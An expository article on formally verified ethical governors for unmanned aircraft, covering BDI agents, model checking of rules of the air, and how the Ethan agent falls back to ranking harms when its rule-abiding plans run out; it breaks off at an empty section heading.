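# Formally verified ethical governors that break rules only when no compliant plan is left

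## Background: rule-following agents and the idea of a governor

A formally verified ethical governor is software that makes decisions for an autonomous machine, such as an unmanned aircraft. The machine normally follows a set of rules. When it has no plan left that obeys them, the governor compares the remaining plans by the harms each one risks and picks the least bad. "Formally verified" means that a mathematical proof covers this choice. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues proposed the design for unmanned aircraft in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, a 2013 conference paper from the University of Liverpool, and built a prototype programming language for it called Ethan.

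When two aircraft approach each other head-on, the British rules of the air require each to turn right (Civil Aviation Authority, *SERA.3210 Right-of-way*). An unmanned aircraft can easily follow that rule. But if a badly trained student is flying the other aircraft and turns left, the two stay on a collision course, and another right turn may not help. A human pilot would break the rule and turn left, which might save the student's life.

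That pilot would be within the law. Under the CAA's *SERA.2010 Responsibilities*, the pilot-in-command may depart from the rules where this is "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety". The US federal regulations, published online as the eCFR, have the same kind of exception for crewed aircraft (*§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*) and small drones (*§ 107.21 In-flight emergency*). Each exception leaves the decision to a person, and none contains a test that a programmer could copy into code.

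That person may soon be further from the controls. The US Federal Aviation Administration has proposed a rule, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), industry groups warned that the rule would in effect rule out hands-on piloting, since flight coordinators would send high-level commands through automated systems. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026. If it takes effect as proposed, software will probably have to handle some emergencies that the older rules leave to a pilot's judgement.

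Regulators have never had to prove that a human pilot would break the rules only for good reasons. Fisher, Dennis and Webster point out in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* that a safety case for an aircraft usually just assumes the pilot is benevolent. Because an assessor can inspect a program in advance, but not a pilot's intentions, Dennis and colleagues wanted to turn this unwritten expectation into an explicit requirement that could serve as evidence when a manufacturer applies for certification.

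### The agent and the layers below it

The program is a BDI agent, which chooses its actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are stored information about itself and its surroundings, and may be incomplete or false. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is now pursuing. These psychological words are labels for data. For example, "the agent believes that the brakes have failed" means that its store of beliefs contains that entry, or that it can deduce it from other entries.

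The agent also has a plan library, a set of plans that a programmer has written in advance. Each plan has the form

trigger : guard ← body

The trigger is an event, typically a new goal or a new belief. The guard is a condition that must hold before the agent may use the plan, and the body is the list of steps to carry out. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, the trigger is the goal of eating, and the guard is that the agent believes it has money and no food. The steps in the body are to adopt the goal of getting to the shop, buy food, adopt the goal of getting home, eat, and record the belief that it has eaten. Getting to the shop is a goal, so the agent has to find another plan for it, while buying food is an action that the agent delegates to another part of the system.

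The 2013 aircraft agent has a similar plan for the head-on encounter. The plan's trigger is the goal of avoiding a collision, and its guard requires the agent to believe that the aircraft is in its emergency-avoidance phase and has no route yet. In the body, the agent requests a right-turn route, waits for it, follows it, and pauses to see whether the danger has passed. The plan doesn't state the rule of the air, and the agent follows the rule because the programmer specified a right turn.

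In the hybrid architecture that Fisher and colleagues describe for an aircraft, the bottom layer is the hardware (propulsion, sensors and actuators). The middle layer is continuous control, such as an autopilot, which can fly the aircraft to a given destination. The top layer is the agent, which chooses the destination and steps in again only if the destination changes or something unexpected happens. Engineers can then examine each layer by the method that suits it, using real-world tests for the hardware, mathematical analysis and simulation for the control layer, and logical proof for the agent.

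Proof is feasible for the agent at the top of the system because it can respond to a limited set of on/off alerts, which leaves a finite number of situations to check. Speeds, angles and fuel levels vary continuously, so no search could cover all their values, but the agent rarely needs the exact values. The control layer can, for example, alert it when fuel falls below a threshold. Dennis and colleagues also concentrate on the agent because certification authorities already know the lower-level procedures from conventional aircraft.

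### Model checking

Model checking automatically searches every possible run of a program, or of a model of it, to see whether a stated property always holds. For example, consider a simple aircraft agent that tracks only whether an intruder is ahead and which way the aircraft is heading. One plan turns the aircraft left at a waypoint. Another turns it right when an intruder appears, but the programmer has mistakenly given that plan the guard "heading straight". After reacting to each sensor reading, the agent is in one of four states.

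| State | Believes an intruder is ahead | Believes it is heading | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | no | straight | Waypoint turn, Avoidance |
| Waypoint turn | no | left | Cruise, Conflict |
| Avoidance | yes | right | Cruise |
| Conflict | yes | left | Waypoint turn, Avoidance |

The requirement is that whenever the agent believes an intruder is ahead, it believes it is heading right. The model checker starts in Cruise, follows every transition, and tests the requirement in each state it reaches. Cruise and Waypoint turn pass because in those states the agent does not believe an intruder is ahead. Avoidance also passes. Conflict fails, and the checker returns the path that led to it (Cruise, Waypoint turn, Conflict) as a counterexample. Test flights might easily have missed this fault, because it occurs only when an intruder appears in the middle of a left turn.

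Now the programmer deletes the carelessly written guard. If an intruder appears during a waypoint turn, the agent moves to Avoidance, and no path leads to Conflict any more. The second search visits three states and stops because every transition leads back to a state it has already tested. The aircraft could cycle through these states forever, but it cannot reach any others, so the requirement holds on every run, however long.

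In symbols, the requirement is

□(B intruder → B right)

The box □ means "always", that is, at every moment from now on. The letter B means "the agent believes", and the arrow means "if … then". Fisher and colleagues verified a formula of this shape for the head-on rule. They also give one for a robot that searches a disaster area for survivors:

□(B can leave → (B found ∨ B area empty))

Here ∨ means "or". If the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found a person or that the area is empty. The formula can be true even if a survivor is still lying under rubble where the sensors cannot reach.

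Many model checkers require someone to first write an abstract model of the program, which may differ from the program in important ways. The tool behind this work, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), runs the agent program itself on a modified Java virtual machine. When a sensor reading might or might not arrive, AJPF follows both branches. It therefore checks the agent against every combination of inputs, including some that would never occur in flight, and nobody has to model the weather or the other pilot. However, the number of states grows quickly with the number of inputs.

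The belief operator B also limits what such a proof can establish. Fisher and colleagues verify the agent's choices but not their real-world results, for two reasons. First, no model of the real world is ever exact, so no proof about actual outcomes could be complete. Second, people judge one another in much the same way. They consider a person to have behaved safely if that person weighed all the available information and competently took the safest course, even if the information was wrong. An assessor can then distinguish an agent that knowingly chose a dangerous option from one that did so unknowingly. This seems a fair standard for blame, but an aircraft that chooses impeccably can still kill people on the ground if its sensor data is bad. Fisher and colleagues accept that the accuracy of the beliefs needs a separate analysis, using other techniques.

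### From a veto to a ranking

An ethical governor is the part of a system that vetoes or ranks proposed actions on ethical grounds before the machine carries them out. The idea comes from weapons research. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, designed such a component for armed drones and named it after the governor that kept a steam engine within safe limits. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, write that this group is generally credited with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

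Arkin's governor sits between the software that proposes a strike and the hardware that would carry it out. It turns sensor and mission data into logical statements, for instance that the target is near a cultural landmark, and tests them against a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The governor blocks the strike if it breaks any prohibition or if no obligation to engage applies. Only a strike that passes both tests goes on to a search for the weapon and release position that would do the least collateral damage. In one simulated scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it had permission to attack. A cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the strike and the drone resumed its mission.

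A prohibition of this sort is a hard constraint, which the machine may not break under any circumstances. Dennis and colleagues cite Turilli's argument for treating machines this way. People can choose to disregard an ethical rule and face the punishment, but the threat of punishment has no effect on a machine, so the rule has to prevent the action beforehand. This may well be right about punishment, but it assumes that some permitted action is always available. The armed drone has one, since it can hold its fire.

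An aircraft in trouble may have no such default. In one scenario that Dennis and colleagues developed from talks with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot, an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway straight ahead. Turning either way risks damaging the unmanned aircraft, which could also hit the runway lights on the left or a member of the airport staff who has strayed to the right. A governor that could only veto plans would reject all three routes, and the aircraft would roll straight on towards the manned one.

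The 2013 design makes the constraints soft. Each thing the agent should avoid, such as colliding with people, is a *concern*, which the agent may violate when it has no better option. Each concern has a *rank*, a whole number that is higher for worse violations. The concerns and their ranks in a given context, such as a phase of flight, make up the agent's *ethical policy*. Arkin's governor was a separate module that intercepted an action already chosen, whereas this one is inside the agent and compares plans before the agent commits to any of them. In Ethan, this comparison matters only after the agent has run out of plans in its ordinary library.

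Ethan's concerns are soft, but they are all in force at once, and each still applies after the agent has violated another. For example, the concern about people still applies to an aircraft that is about to hit the runway lights. This differs from the "contrary-to-duty" obligations that logicians have long discussed, which come into force only when someone has neglected an earlier duty. A duty to repair a fence, for instance, arises only if someone has neglected the duty not to damage it.

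The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, calls a machine implicitly ethical if its designers have built ethical considerations into its fixed responses, as with a cockpit device that warns of an aircraft on a collision path. An explicitly ethical machine applies ethical principles to varied situations and resolves conflicts between them. Dennis and Fisher place Ethan in the explicit class, although its ordinary plan library, where the head-on rule appears only as the word "right", looks implicit. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the difference between the classes is sometimes one of degree.

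The abstract of the journal article that followed, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), describes a theoretical framework for ethical plan selection and an agent that incorporates "a given ethical policy". Model checking can then show that this agent chooses, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan". Because the policy comes from outside, the proof does not show whether it is a good one, and "available" limits the comparison to the plans the agent has.

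The guarantee depends on what the agent believes. Suppose nobody has detected the member of staff to the right of the runway in the brake-failure scenario. Turning right then appears to risk only the aircraft itself, so it seems less serious than hitting the runway lights or the manned aircraft. The agent turns right, towards the person, and its behaviour still satisfies the proof.

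## Writing down the rules and proving that normal behaviour obeys them

Falling back on ethical reasoning makes sense only if the agent's ordinary plans obey the rules. Ethan's designers assumed that they do, and some of the same researchers had earlier shown how to check this. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), Webster, Fisher and colleagues rewrote three British rules of the air as formulas in temporal logic, which has operators for time such as □. They used two model checkers to test an unmanned aircraft's decision-making program against these formulas.

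They chose these rules:

- Two aircraft that approach each other head-on must each turn right.
- An aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left, unless it has instructions to the contrary.
- An aircraft must not taxi on an aerodrome without permission.

The three rules suited a simple flight from taxiing to landing and did not mention specific heights or distances, which the researchers had left out of their model. Webster and colleagues also wanted rules that could conflict. An aircraft that meets another head-on near an aerodrome must turn right under one rule and left under another.

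### The head-on rule, from legal text to formula

The table shows how the researchers treated each phrase of the head-on rule.

| Legal wording | Treatment in the formula |
|---|---|
| "approaching head-on, or approximately so" | A yes/no alert from a sensor unit, called objectIsApproaching |
| "in the air" | No term of its own, since the program receives these alerts only once it is airborne |
| "danger of collision" | The same yes/no alert |
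| "each shall" | □ (always), for the unmanned aircraft only |
| "alter its course to the right" | The program's direction variable has the value Right |

The result is

□(objectIsApproaching → direction = Right)

The formula is exact only because it does not define the vague words. The sensor's designer has to decide how close an aircraft must come, and how nearly head-on, before the alert goes off.

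AJPF tests what the agent believes, so its version of the formula is

□(B objectIsApproaching → B direction(right))

Both versions require the right turn at the same moment as the alert, so the order of steps in the agent's plan matters. The plan records the new direction first, then the approaching object. If a programmer swapped these steps, the agent would briefly have recorded the object but not the turn, and the check could fail even though the aircraft flew the same path.

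A later paper allows for delay. Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (2014), used the operator ◇ ("eventually"), which means now or at some later moment:

□(B intruderAircraft → ◇B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid))

The formula requires that whenever the agent believes an intruder is on a collision course, it eventually switches to its emergency-avoidance phase. Unlike the rule it translates, the formula doesn't mention turning right. Webster and colleagues consider it an adequate translation because a separate route planner then calculates a route that turns the aircraft right. But the agent would pass the same check if the planner turned left, or if the agent switched phases too late to avoid the collision, since "eventually" sets no deadline. An assessor would need separate evidence that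 the planner turns right and that the agent switches in time.

### Running the checks

SPIN, the simpler of the two model checkers, checks models written in the language PROMELA. The model consisted of an "Executive" that made the decisions, a sensor unit, a navigation manager and air traffic control. The sensor unit and the navigation manager could send alerts at any time. The Executive satisfied all three formulas, and each check took milliseconds.

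First, though, the researchers had to settle the conflict between left and right turns. Their formula for the aerodrome rule is

□((changeHeading ∧ nearAerodrome ∧ ¬toldOtherwise ∧ ¬objectIsApproaching) → ¬(direction = Right))

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The aircraft must not turn right if it needs to change heading near an aerodrome, has no instructions to the contrary, and has nothing approaching it. The condition about approaching objects gives collision avoidance precedence over navigation. It is not in the legal wording that the researchers quote, so they had to add this exception themselves, even with only three rules.

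They then wrote a fuller agent, with 44 plans, in Gwendolen, the BDI programming language that Ethan later extended. AJPF confirmed that this agent also obeyed the three rules. Each check took minutes or hours, but the result applies to the agent program itself.

To test whether AJPF would catch a realistic mistake, the researchers removed the agent's priority for avoiding collisions. When an intruder appeared just as the agent was due to change heading near an aerodrome, the agent started to turn right and then turned left. AJPF found the fault when it checked the head-on formula.

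The 2014 paper lists 23 properties. Seven come from the rules of the air, and fifteen come from interviews with experts about airmanship, which covers what a competent pilot does beyond the written rules, such as checking the fuel before taxiing. The last is a second version of a rule about distance.

One of these checks exposed a bug. The agent is supposed to delete each fuel reading eventually, so that it never holds two at once. AJPF found a violation after 28 states, in just under six minutes. The agent took fuel readings at three points in the flight but deleted them at only two, so it could have approved a route using an old reading. Flight simulations had missed the bug because the aircraft always carried enough fuel.

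After the researchers corrected the plan, AJPF searched 365 states in almost two hours, or about 20 seconds per state. It is slow because it executes the agent's underlying Java code step by step, which took about 1.7 billion instructions here. The two papers give no state counts for the rules of the air, so these figures are only a rough guide to the time and computation such a proof needs.

### Rules about distance

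British rules forbid flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure without written permission. In one of Webster and colleagues' two formalisations of this rule, a sensor warns the agent that it is about to come too close, and the agent must eventually switch to emergency avoidance. This version again relies on the sensor to measure the distance.

The other version modelled a simple airspace, with positions, speeds and headings, in which an intruder flew straight at the aircraft. AJPF could then check directly that the two never came within 500 feet of each other. The researchers varied the range of the aircraft's sensor from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, and the rule held every time.

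The result depends on how realistic the airspace model is. With the longest sensor range, the two aircraft passed 1,129 feet apart in the model but only 820 feet apart in a detailed flight simulator. The main reason seemed to be that the modelled aircraft turned instantly. When the researchers gave it a realistic turn rate, the distance fell to 929 feet, and the rule still held. The model still overestimated the distance by 109 feet, which is tolerable when the margin is over 300 feet but would not be in a closer encounter.

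Adding detail to a model can also make a proof less general. The modelled airspace contained one intruder coming from one direction, while a yes/no alert represents every encounter that could trigger it. Webster and colleagues therefore suggest checking the agent in several models with different levels of detail.

### Why only some of the rules

The British regulations the researchers used run to about 15,000 words, plus illustrations. Liu, a master's student at Liverpool, formalised sixty of the rules but focused on translating them rather than verifying an aircraft. The wording is probably a bigger obstacle than the length. Some rules depend on what is likely, or on what another pilot intends. Another requires an aircraft to leave the landing area "as soon as it is possible to do so" after landing, which neither "always" nor "eventually" expresses.

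Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, judged that formalising the whole document would be impractical and noted that some passages can be read in several ways. They describe the same difficulty with a German traffic rule, which says that a driver who moves left to overtake must not endanger the road users behind. Before formalising it, researchers had to decide what "endanger" meant. Faster translation would help with long rulebooks, but someone would still have to choose between the readings.

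A proof holds only for the chosen reading of the rules. As Sogokon and colleagues point out, it also depends on how accurately the model represents the real aircraft. A model checker cannot detect a misread rule or an inaccurate model, because it only checks the model against the formula it is given.

### Lawful departures from the rules

The formulas for the head-on rule contain no exception for emergencies, but the law does. Under § 91.3(b) in the eCFR, a US pilot in command may deviate from any rule in Part 91, the general flight rules, in an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, but only "to the extent required to meet that emergency". Annex 2 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the worldwide standard, and SERA, the European rules, both allow departures only when "absolutely necessary". At sea, Rule 2(b) of the international collision regulations (COLREG)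 requires mariners to take account of special circumstances that may make a departure from the rules necessary to avoid immediate danger.

A pilot who departs from the rules may take on new duties. According to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a pilot who deviates from an air traffic control clearance in an emergency must notify the controllers as soon as possible and obtain an amended clearance. An agent that made the same decision would also need a plan for carrying out these duties.

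An agent may sometimes even have a duty to depart from a rule. The British rules that Webster and colleagues formalised in 2014 require an aircraft's commander to take "all possible measures" to avoid a collision. An agent that turned right into an aircraft it could have avoided would satisfy the head-on formula but might still break the law.

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) notes that German law at the time did not let drivers exceed the speed limit even to save a life, on the grounds that nobody should endanger one person to save another. Rulebooks differ in the exceptions they allow, so a developer has to check each one before deciding what counts as a violation.

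An emergency left turn may therefore be lawful even though it violates the simplified formula. When Ethan "breaks" a rule, it departs from the rule as the programmer wrote it, and may or may not be breaking the law.

### Where to put the exception

A developer can write the exception into the rule. Webster and colleagues did this in 2011 for an oncoming aircraft that drops its left wing, which suggests that it is about to turn left. They added plans that make the agent turn left as well. The original formula would have been false for this agent, so they replaced it with separate formulas for each thing the other aircraft might intend. One of them is

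□((B objectIsApproaching ∧ B intention(right)) → B direction(right))

The agent must turn left if it believes the other aircraft intends to go left, and right if it does not know. AJPF confirmed that the agent satisfied all of these formulas. The researchers saw no real conflict with the rules of the air, since a human pilot would do the same.

This works when someone has foreseen the emergency and the agent can recognise it from a definite sign. The legal exceptions are much broader. Suppose a developer wrote one in like this:

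□((B objectIsApproaching ∧ ¬B emergency) → B direction(right))

If the agent believes too easily that there is an emergency, it can turn left when there is none and still satisfy the formula. The developer would therefore have to define "emergency" precisely, which the law does not do.

The alternative is to keep the rule simple and leave the exception to the ethical layer, as Ethan does. The simple formula would then be false for the agent as a whole as soon as the agent made an emergency left turn. It stays true only if it is limited to the time before the agent meets its *fallback condition*, the test that lets it consider plans outside its rule-abiding library. If the test is only whether the library has run out of plans, the program can apply it without interpreting any law.

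However, an agent can run out of plans without being in a legal emergency. If its plan library is small, it might run out when a competent pilot could still find a lawful manoeuvre, and breaking the rules would then not be "absolutely necessary". It seems sensible to write exceptions with a clear trigger, such as the dropped wing, into the rules and leave only unforeseen cases to the ethical layer.

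*Integrating civil unmanned aircraft operating autonomously in non-segregated airspace* relies much more heavily on built-in exceptions. Dubot, a researcher at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, drew on aviation documents and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics to draft its eight rules for aircraft that fly themselves. The most important is to avoid injuring people. The aircraft must also obey authorised personnel, protect itself and other property, fly predictably and respect rights of way, but the safety rule overrides any of these duties that conflict with it.

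Dubot gives the example of a crewed aircraft converging very quickly on an unmanned one. The unmanned aircraft may violate the right of way of another unmanned aircraft, and risk its own destruction, to protect the people on board the crewed one. Dubot worries that other airspace users might take advantage of such rules. A pilot could, for instance, push in front of an unmanned aircraft, knowing that it would always yield.

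Dubot also proposed a shorter list of three rules, which puts obedience to humans above safety because the public might then accept autonomous aircraft more readily. If an operator's order would lead to a collision that only the aircraft's sensors have detected, the aircraft disobeys under the long list and obeys under the short one. Building in exceptions like this already means ranking harms. A model checker could verify an agent against either list, so the developer still has to justify the order of the rules.

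### Aircraft without a pilot on board

The aviation exceptions let a pilot in command decide, and it is unclear how far they cover software. In the United States, § 91.3(b) does not generally apply to small drones, because the Code of Federal Regulations excludes aircraft governed by Part 107 from Part 91, apart from a few listed provisions. Part 107 has its own emergency exception, but it applies to the remote pilot.

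Webster and colleagues (2014) cite British guidance that an unmanned aircraft should be as safe as a crewed one and behave equivalently. This is a reason to build an agent that can depart from the rules as a good pilot would, but it does not give the agent a pilot's legal authority. Webster and colleagues assume that a remote pilot can always take control, but they point out that the aircraft has to fly itself, at least briefly, if the radio link fails. The pilot may then not know that there is an emergency. A manufacturer would probably have to persuade the regulator that the pilot or operator had authorised the agent's departures from the rules in advance.

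The proposed US rule for flights beyond the operator's sight, Part 108, would make this question more pressing. It would cover unmanned aircraft weighing up to 1,320 pounds, including payload, and flying up to 400 feet above the ground, according to *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025). Ryan reports that the White House's regulatory review office has had the final rule since 10 July 2026 and that the legal deadline for issuing it is 7 December.

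The proposal would also require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically to yield to Part 108 drones in some circumstances, though not when arriving at or departing from an airport, or over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comment on this provision in January 2026. If the FAA keeps it, the right-of-way formulas will need a new condition for whether the other aircraft is broadcasting its position, and developers will have to rerun the affected proofs.

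## Deciding when the agent may leave the rules

Under Ethan's fallback condition, the agent may look beyond its library of rule-abiding plans if none of them fits the situation or if it has already tried all those that do. Dennis called this design "Ethical Reasoning as a Fall Back" in a 2021 talk, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*.

### Ethan's reasoning cycle

An agent written in Gwendolen, the language that Ethan extends, can have several intentions at once, each stored as a stack of steps. The agent carries out the top step of each intention in turn and keeps checking its sensors and messages for new information. When a step calls for a new plan, the agent picks one whose trigger and guard fit and adds that plan's steps to the stack.

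Dennis and colleagues changed the way the agent picks a plan. An Ethan agent works like this:

1. It collects the plans that fit the goal and whose guards are true, leaving out any that it has already used for this goal.
2. If there are any plans left, it selects the most ethical one. Plans in the ordinary library carry no list of violated concerns, so they all count as equally ethical.
3. It records that plan as tried for this goal and carries it out.
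4. If it still has not achieved the goal, it goes back to step 1 with one plan fewer.
5. If step 1 finds no plans, the agent sends an external planner its goal and the concerns that apply in the current context. The planner returns new plans, each with an annotation listing the concerns it might violate. The agent adds these plans to its library and goes back to step 1.

In set notation, the plans available for a goal g are

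available(g) = {p ∈ library : g triggers p, the guard of p is true, p ∉ tried(g)}

Here ∈ means "belongs to" and ∉ means "does not belong to". The agent meets the fallback condition when this set is empty. Danger, harm and the law are not part of the condition.

An agent can meet the condition without trying any plan first. In the brake-failure scenario, the plans for requesting and following a take-off route both require the agent to believe that all is well. Once it believes that the brakes have failed, neither plan applies, and the agent calls the planner straight away.

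The agent sends the planner the concerns that apply but not how it ranks them. Dennis and colleagues considered sending the whole policy, so that the planner could compare plans itself and return only the best one, but decided against it because they thought revealing the policy could sometimes be undesirable. For instance, if another company ran the planner, that company could learn which harms the aircraft would accept first, and other airspace users might exploit that knowledge. This secrecy is only partial, because a planner with access to the agent's choices could gradually infer the ranks.

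Keeping the comparison inside the agent also lets AJPF check it. A choice made inside an external planner would need separate evidence. The prototype had no general planner. For each scenario, Dennis and colleagues instead wrote a stand-in that returned a fixed set of annotated plans.

### The erratic intruder

The clearest example of the cycle is an unmanned aircraft cruising through civil airspace when its sensor detects another aircraft approaching head-on. The other pilot may be malicious or just badly trained. The agent switches to its emergency-avoidance phase and adopts the goal of avoiding a collision. Its library contains one plan for this goal, the right turn that the rules require. The agent makes the turn and then waits for a set time.

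If the right turn had worked, the alert would have disappeared and the agent would have gone back to cruising. But the intruder is still approaching, and the agent has no other plan that fits, so it calls the planner, which returns three plans.

| Plan | Concerns it may violate | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | The turn-right rule | 2 |
| Emergency landing | The 500-foot rule; colliding with objects on the ground; colliding with aircraft | 2, 3, 4 |
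| Return to base | Colliding with aircraft | 4 |

The agent first compares the worst concern that each plan might violate. The left turn's worst concern ranks only 2, so the agent turns left. The intruder matches the change of course again, which leaves only returning to base or making an emergency landing. Both risk a collision with an aircraft, but the emergency landing also risks hitting something on the ground and breaks the 500-foot rule, so the agent returns to base. This time it avoids the collision.

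### What "no compliant plan" means

Returning to base breaks neither of the two rules of the air on the list of concerns, so a compliant plan was available when the agent broke the turn-right rule by turning left. "No compliant plan left" is true only of the agent's own library, just before the agent calls the planner. After that, the turn-right rule is one of four ranked concerns, and the agent will violate it to avoid a risk ranked as worse.

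This seems the right choice here. An agent that took any compliant plan before considering breaking a rule would have returned to base first, risking a mid-air collision to obey a rule meant to prevent one. But Ethan can break a rule while a compliant plan remains, so a manufacturer should not promise a regulator that such an aircraft breaks rules only when no compliant plan exists.

Short descriptions of Ethan can hide this point. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) write in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* that the agent never carries out a plan it knows is unethical unless it has no ethical plan to choose. That is accurate if an ethical plan is one that violates no concern at all, a definition that excludes the return to base because it risks a collision. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) describes Ethan as a system for cases where air navigation regulations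 conflict. In the intruder scenario, however, the agent calls the planner when it runs out of plans, whether or not any regulations conflict.

The agent can look beyond its library and still find a plan that violates nothing. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe an emergency landing where the options are a public road, a field with power lines, a field with people in it and possibly an empty field. Landing in the empty field violates no concern, so the agent lands on the road only if no empty field is available.

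### How the condition can go wrong

After carrying out a plan, the agent waits for a set time to see whether it has worked. If this time is too short, the agent treats a working plan as a failure. Suppose two aircraft fly towards each other at 50 metres per second each, and the sensor detects the intruder 5,000 metres away, 50 seconds before they would meet. If any successful turn takes 20 seconds to clear the alert, an agent that waits only 10 seconds will abandon a right turn that is working and turn left. If the other pilot has obeyed the rule and also turned right, the left turn brings the two aircraft back towards each other.

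Waiting too long is also dangerous. An agent that waits 40 seconds has only 10 left for its second plan. It must wait between 20 and 30 seconds to fit in two full attempts. Three attempts, as in the intruder scenario, would take 60 seconds, so no waiting time is suitable at this speed and range. These figures are rough because each turn also changes the closing speed, but a developer has to do this calculation for the real aircraft and sensor.

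The planner's plans also need a waiting time. In the published code, each is a single command to follow a route, with no wait after it. Unless that command makes the agent wait until the manoeuvre is complete, the agent could give up on the left turn almost as soon as it starts.

Model checking like that used by Dennis and colleagues will not reveal a badly chosen waiting time, because AJPF explores runs in which a plan succeeds or fails but does not model how long a real aircraft takes to turn. The fault is more likely to appear in a flight simulator, where the aircraft breaks the rule even though the other pilot has obeyed it. In a flight log, the sign would be two plan choices separated by less time than the aircraft needs to complete a turn.

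The agent can also stay within the rules for too long, because a plan counts as available even if it cannot help. In the code for the brake-failure scenario, for example, if the agent learned of the failure before it had polled the aircraft's sensors, it would carry out its polling plan before calling the planner, because the polling plan would still be available. This would probably take very little time, but a plan that asked air traffic control for advice and waited a minute for an answer could use up all the time left to avoid a collision.

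The agent uses each plan only once per goal, so a useless plan that finishes can only delay the fallback, but one that never finishes can prevent it. The right-turn plan suspends its intention until a route arrives, and the published code sets no time limit. If the route planner crashes, the agent never judges the right turn a failure, so it never asks for other plans.

A developer could use AJPF to look for this fault. If the agent recorded each call to the planner as a belief, the formula would be

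□(B intruder → ◇(¬B intruder ∨ B plannerCalled))

Whenever the agent believes there is an intruder, it must eventually either stop believing this or call the planner. If the model allows a run in which a route never arrives, AJPF will return that run as a counterexample.

The formula would not catch a flickering sensor. The agent believes it has avoided a collision whenever it does not believe an intruder is approaching head-on. If the sensor briefly loses the intruder, the agent concludes it has achieved its goal and resumes cruising. When the alert returns, it adopts the goal again. Ethan links its record of tried plans to a particular goal, so the right turn may now count as untried, and the agent could keep turning right without ever reaching the fallback. The log would list the same goal repeatedly, with no call to the planner.

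A small library can also make the agent break a rule unnecessarily. In the intruder scenario, a pilot who had already turned right might have turned more sharply or descended. If the planner finds such a manoeuvre itself, the agent will choose it, because a plan with no violations beats any plan that has one. Otherwise, the agent can still be proved to have chosen the best plan it had. An experienced pilot who reviewed simulated encounters could spot the missing manoeuvre. Frequent calls to the planner in ordinary traffic would also suggest that the library is too small, since Dennis and colleagues intended the planner for unforeseen circumstances.

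Dennis and colleagues treated the ordinary plans as "ethical by default", but a plan can obey every rule that the developer formalised and still cause harm. This failure never triggers the fallback, and it is the hardest to detect from inside the agent. For example, a glider might be just to the right of the unmanned aircraft when the intruder appears. The right turn satisfies the head-on formula and has no annotation about the glider, so the agent turns into the glider without considering another plan.

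A proof about how the agent chooses between violations would still hold in this case, because the agent has recorded no violation. To find the fault, an assessor would have to test the ordinary plans in situations their programmer may not have considered, such as an encounter with traffic on both sides.

### Checking every action

A governor that examined every plan could catch the turn into the glider, provided it had data showing the glider was there. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes rule-based governors that must approve every plan in this way. It also notes that systems with rules fixed in advance struggle with situations their designers did not anticipate. A veto alone would not resolve an emergency like the brake failure.

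Some machines need constant checking because their routine work raises ethical questions. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) describes a care robot that reminds a resident to take medication. Its ethical layer checks each possible action against two rules. The robot must not disobey the resident's instructions, and it must tell a care worker if the resident acknowledges a reminder but does not take the medication. At every step, the layer also calculates how each action would affect the resident's wellbeing and autonomy. Ethan's fallback would be little use to this robot because it could nearly always find something else to try, such as another reminder. The hard question is how far to press a resident who refuses.

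In ordinary flight, by contrast, a permanent check would probably often have nothing to weigh up, because Dennis and Fisher (2018) expect at most one ethical consideration to be at stake in most everyday situations. The check would also take time, and they note that most of the systems they reviewed had to make compromises over speed. One robot simulated all its possible actions to predict their consequences, while a later version simulated only a selection.

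Constant checking would also weaken the rules. If Ethan compared annotated plans from the start, the turn-right rule would be a concern of rank 2 in every encounter. The agent might then turn left as soon as it saw an intruder, because its planner had predicted that a right turn could hit an object on the ground, a concern of rank 3. Even minor damage would be enough, since Ethan checks only whether a plan risks violating a concern, not how badly. Other pilots expect the aircraft to turn right, and it would be dangerous to surprise them often.

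With a fallback, by contrast, the agent obeys the rules until its library has no compliant plan left, however poor the planner's predictions are. Until then, the proofs that its normal behaviour follows the rules also remain valid. These are good reasons to prefer a fallback for an aircraft that shares airspace with human pilots, even though the agent will sometimes carry out a harmful plan because it complies with the rules.

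A developer could combine the two approaches by checking the ordinary plans against only the most serious concerns. If a right turn would probably hit another aircraft, the agent would treat that plan as unavailable and move on to the next. Minor concerns would still not override a rule. The agent would then need accurate predictions in normal flight as well, but only about a few serious harms.

Another option is to change what triggers the request for new plans. In 2018, Dennis and Fisher reported that researchers at the Bristol Robotics Lab were working on a robot whose ethical layer would request more options if the existing ones were not ethical enough. *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) shows a design of this kind, in which a planner can supply further plans to the ethical layer. Such a robot can look for a better plan while it still has untried ones, whereas Ethan has to use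 them up first.

### Handing over to a human

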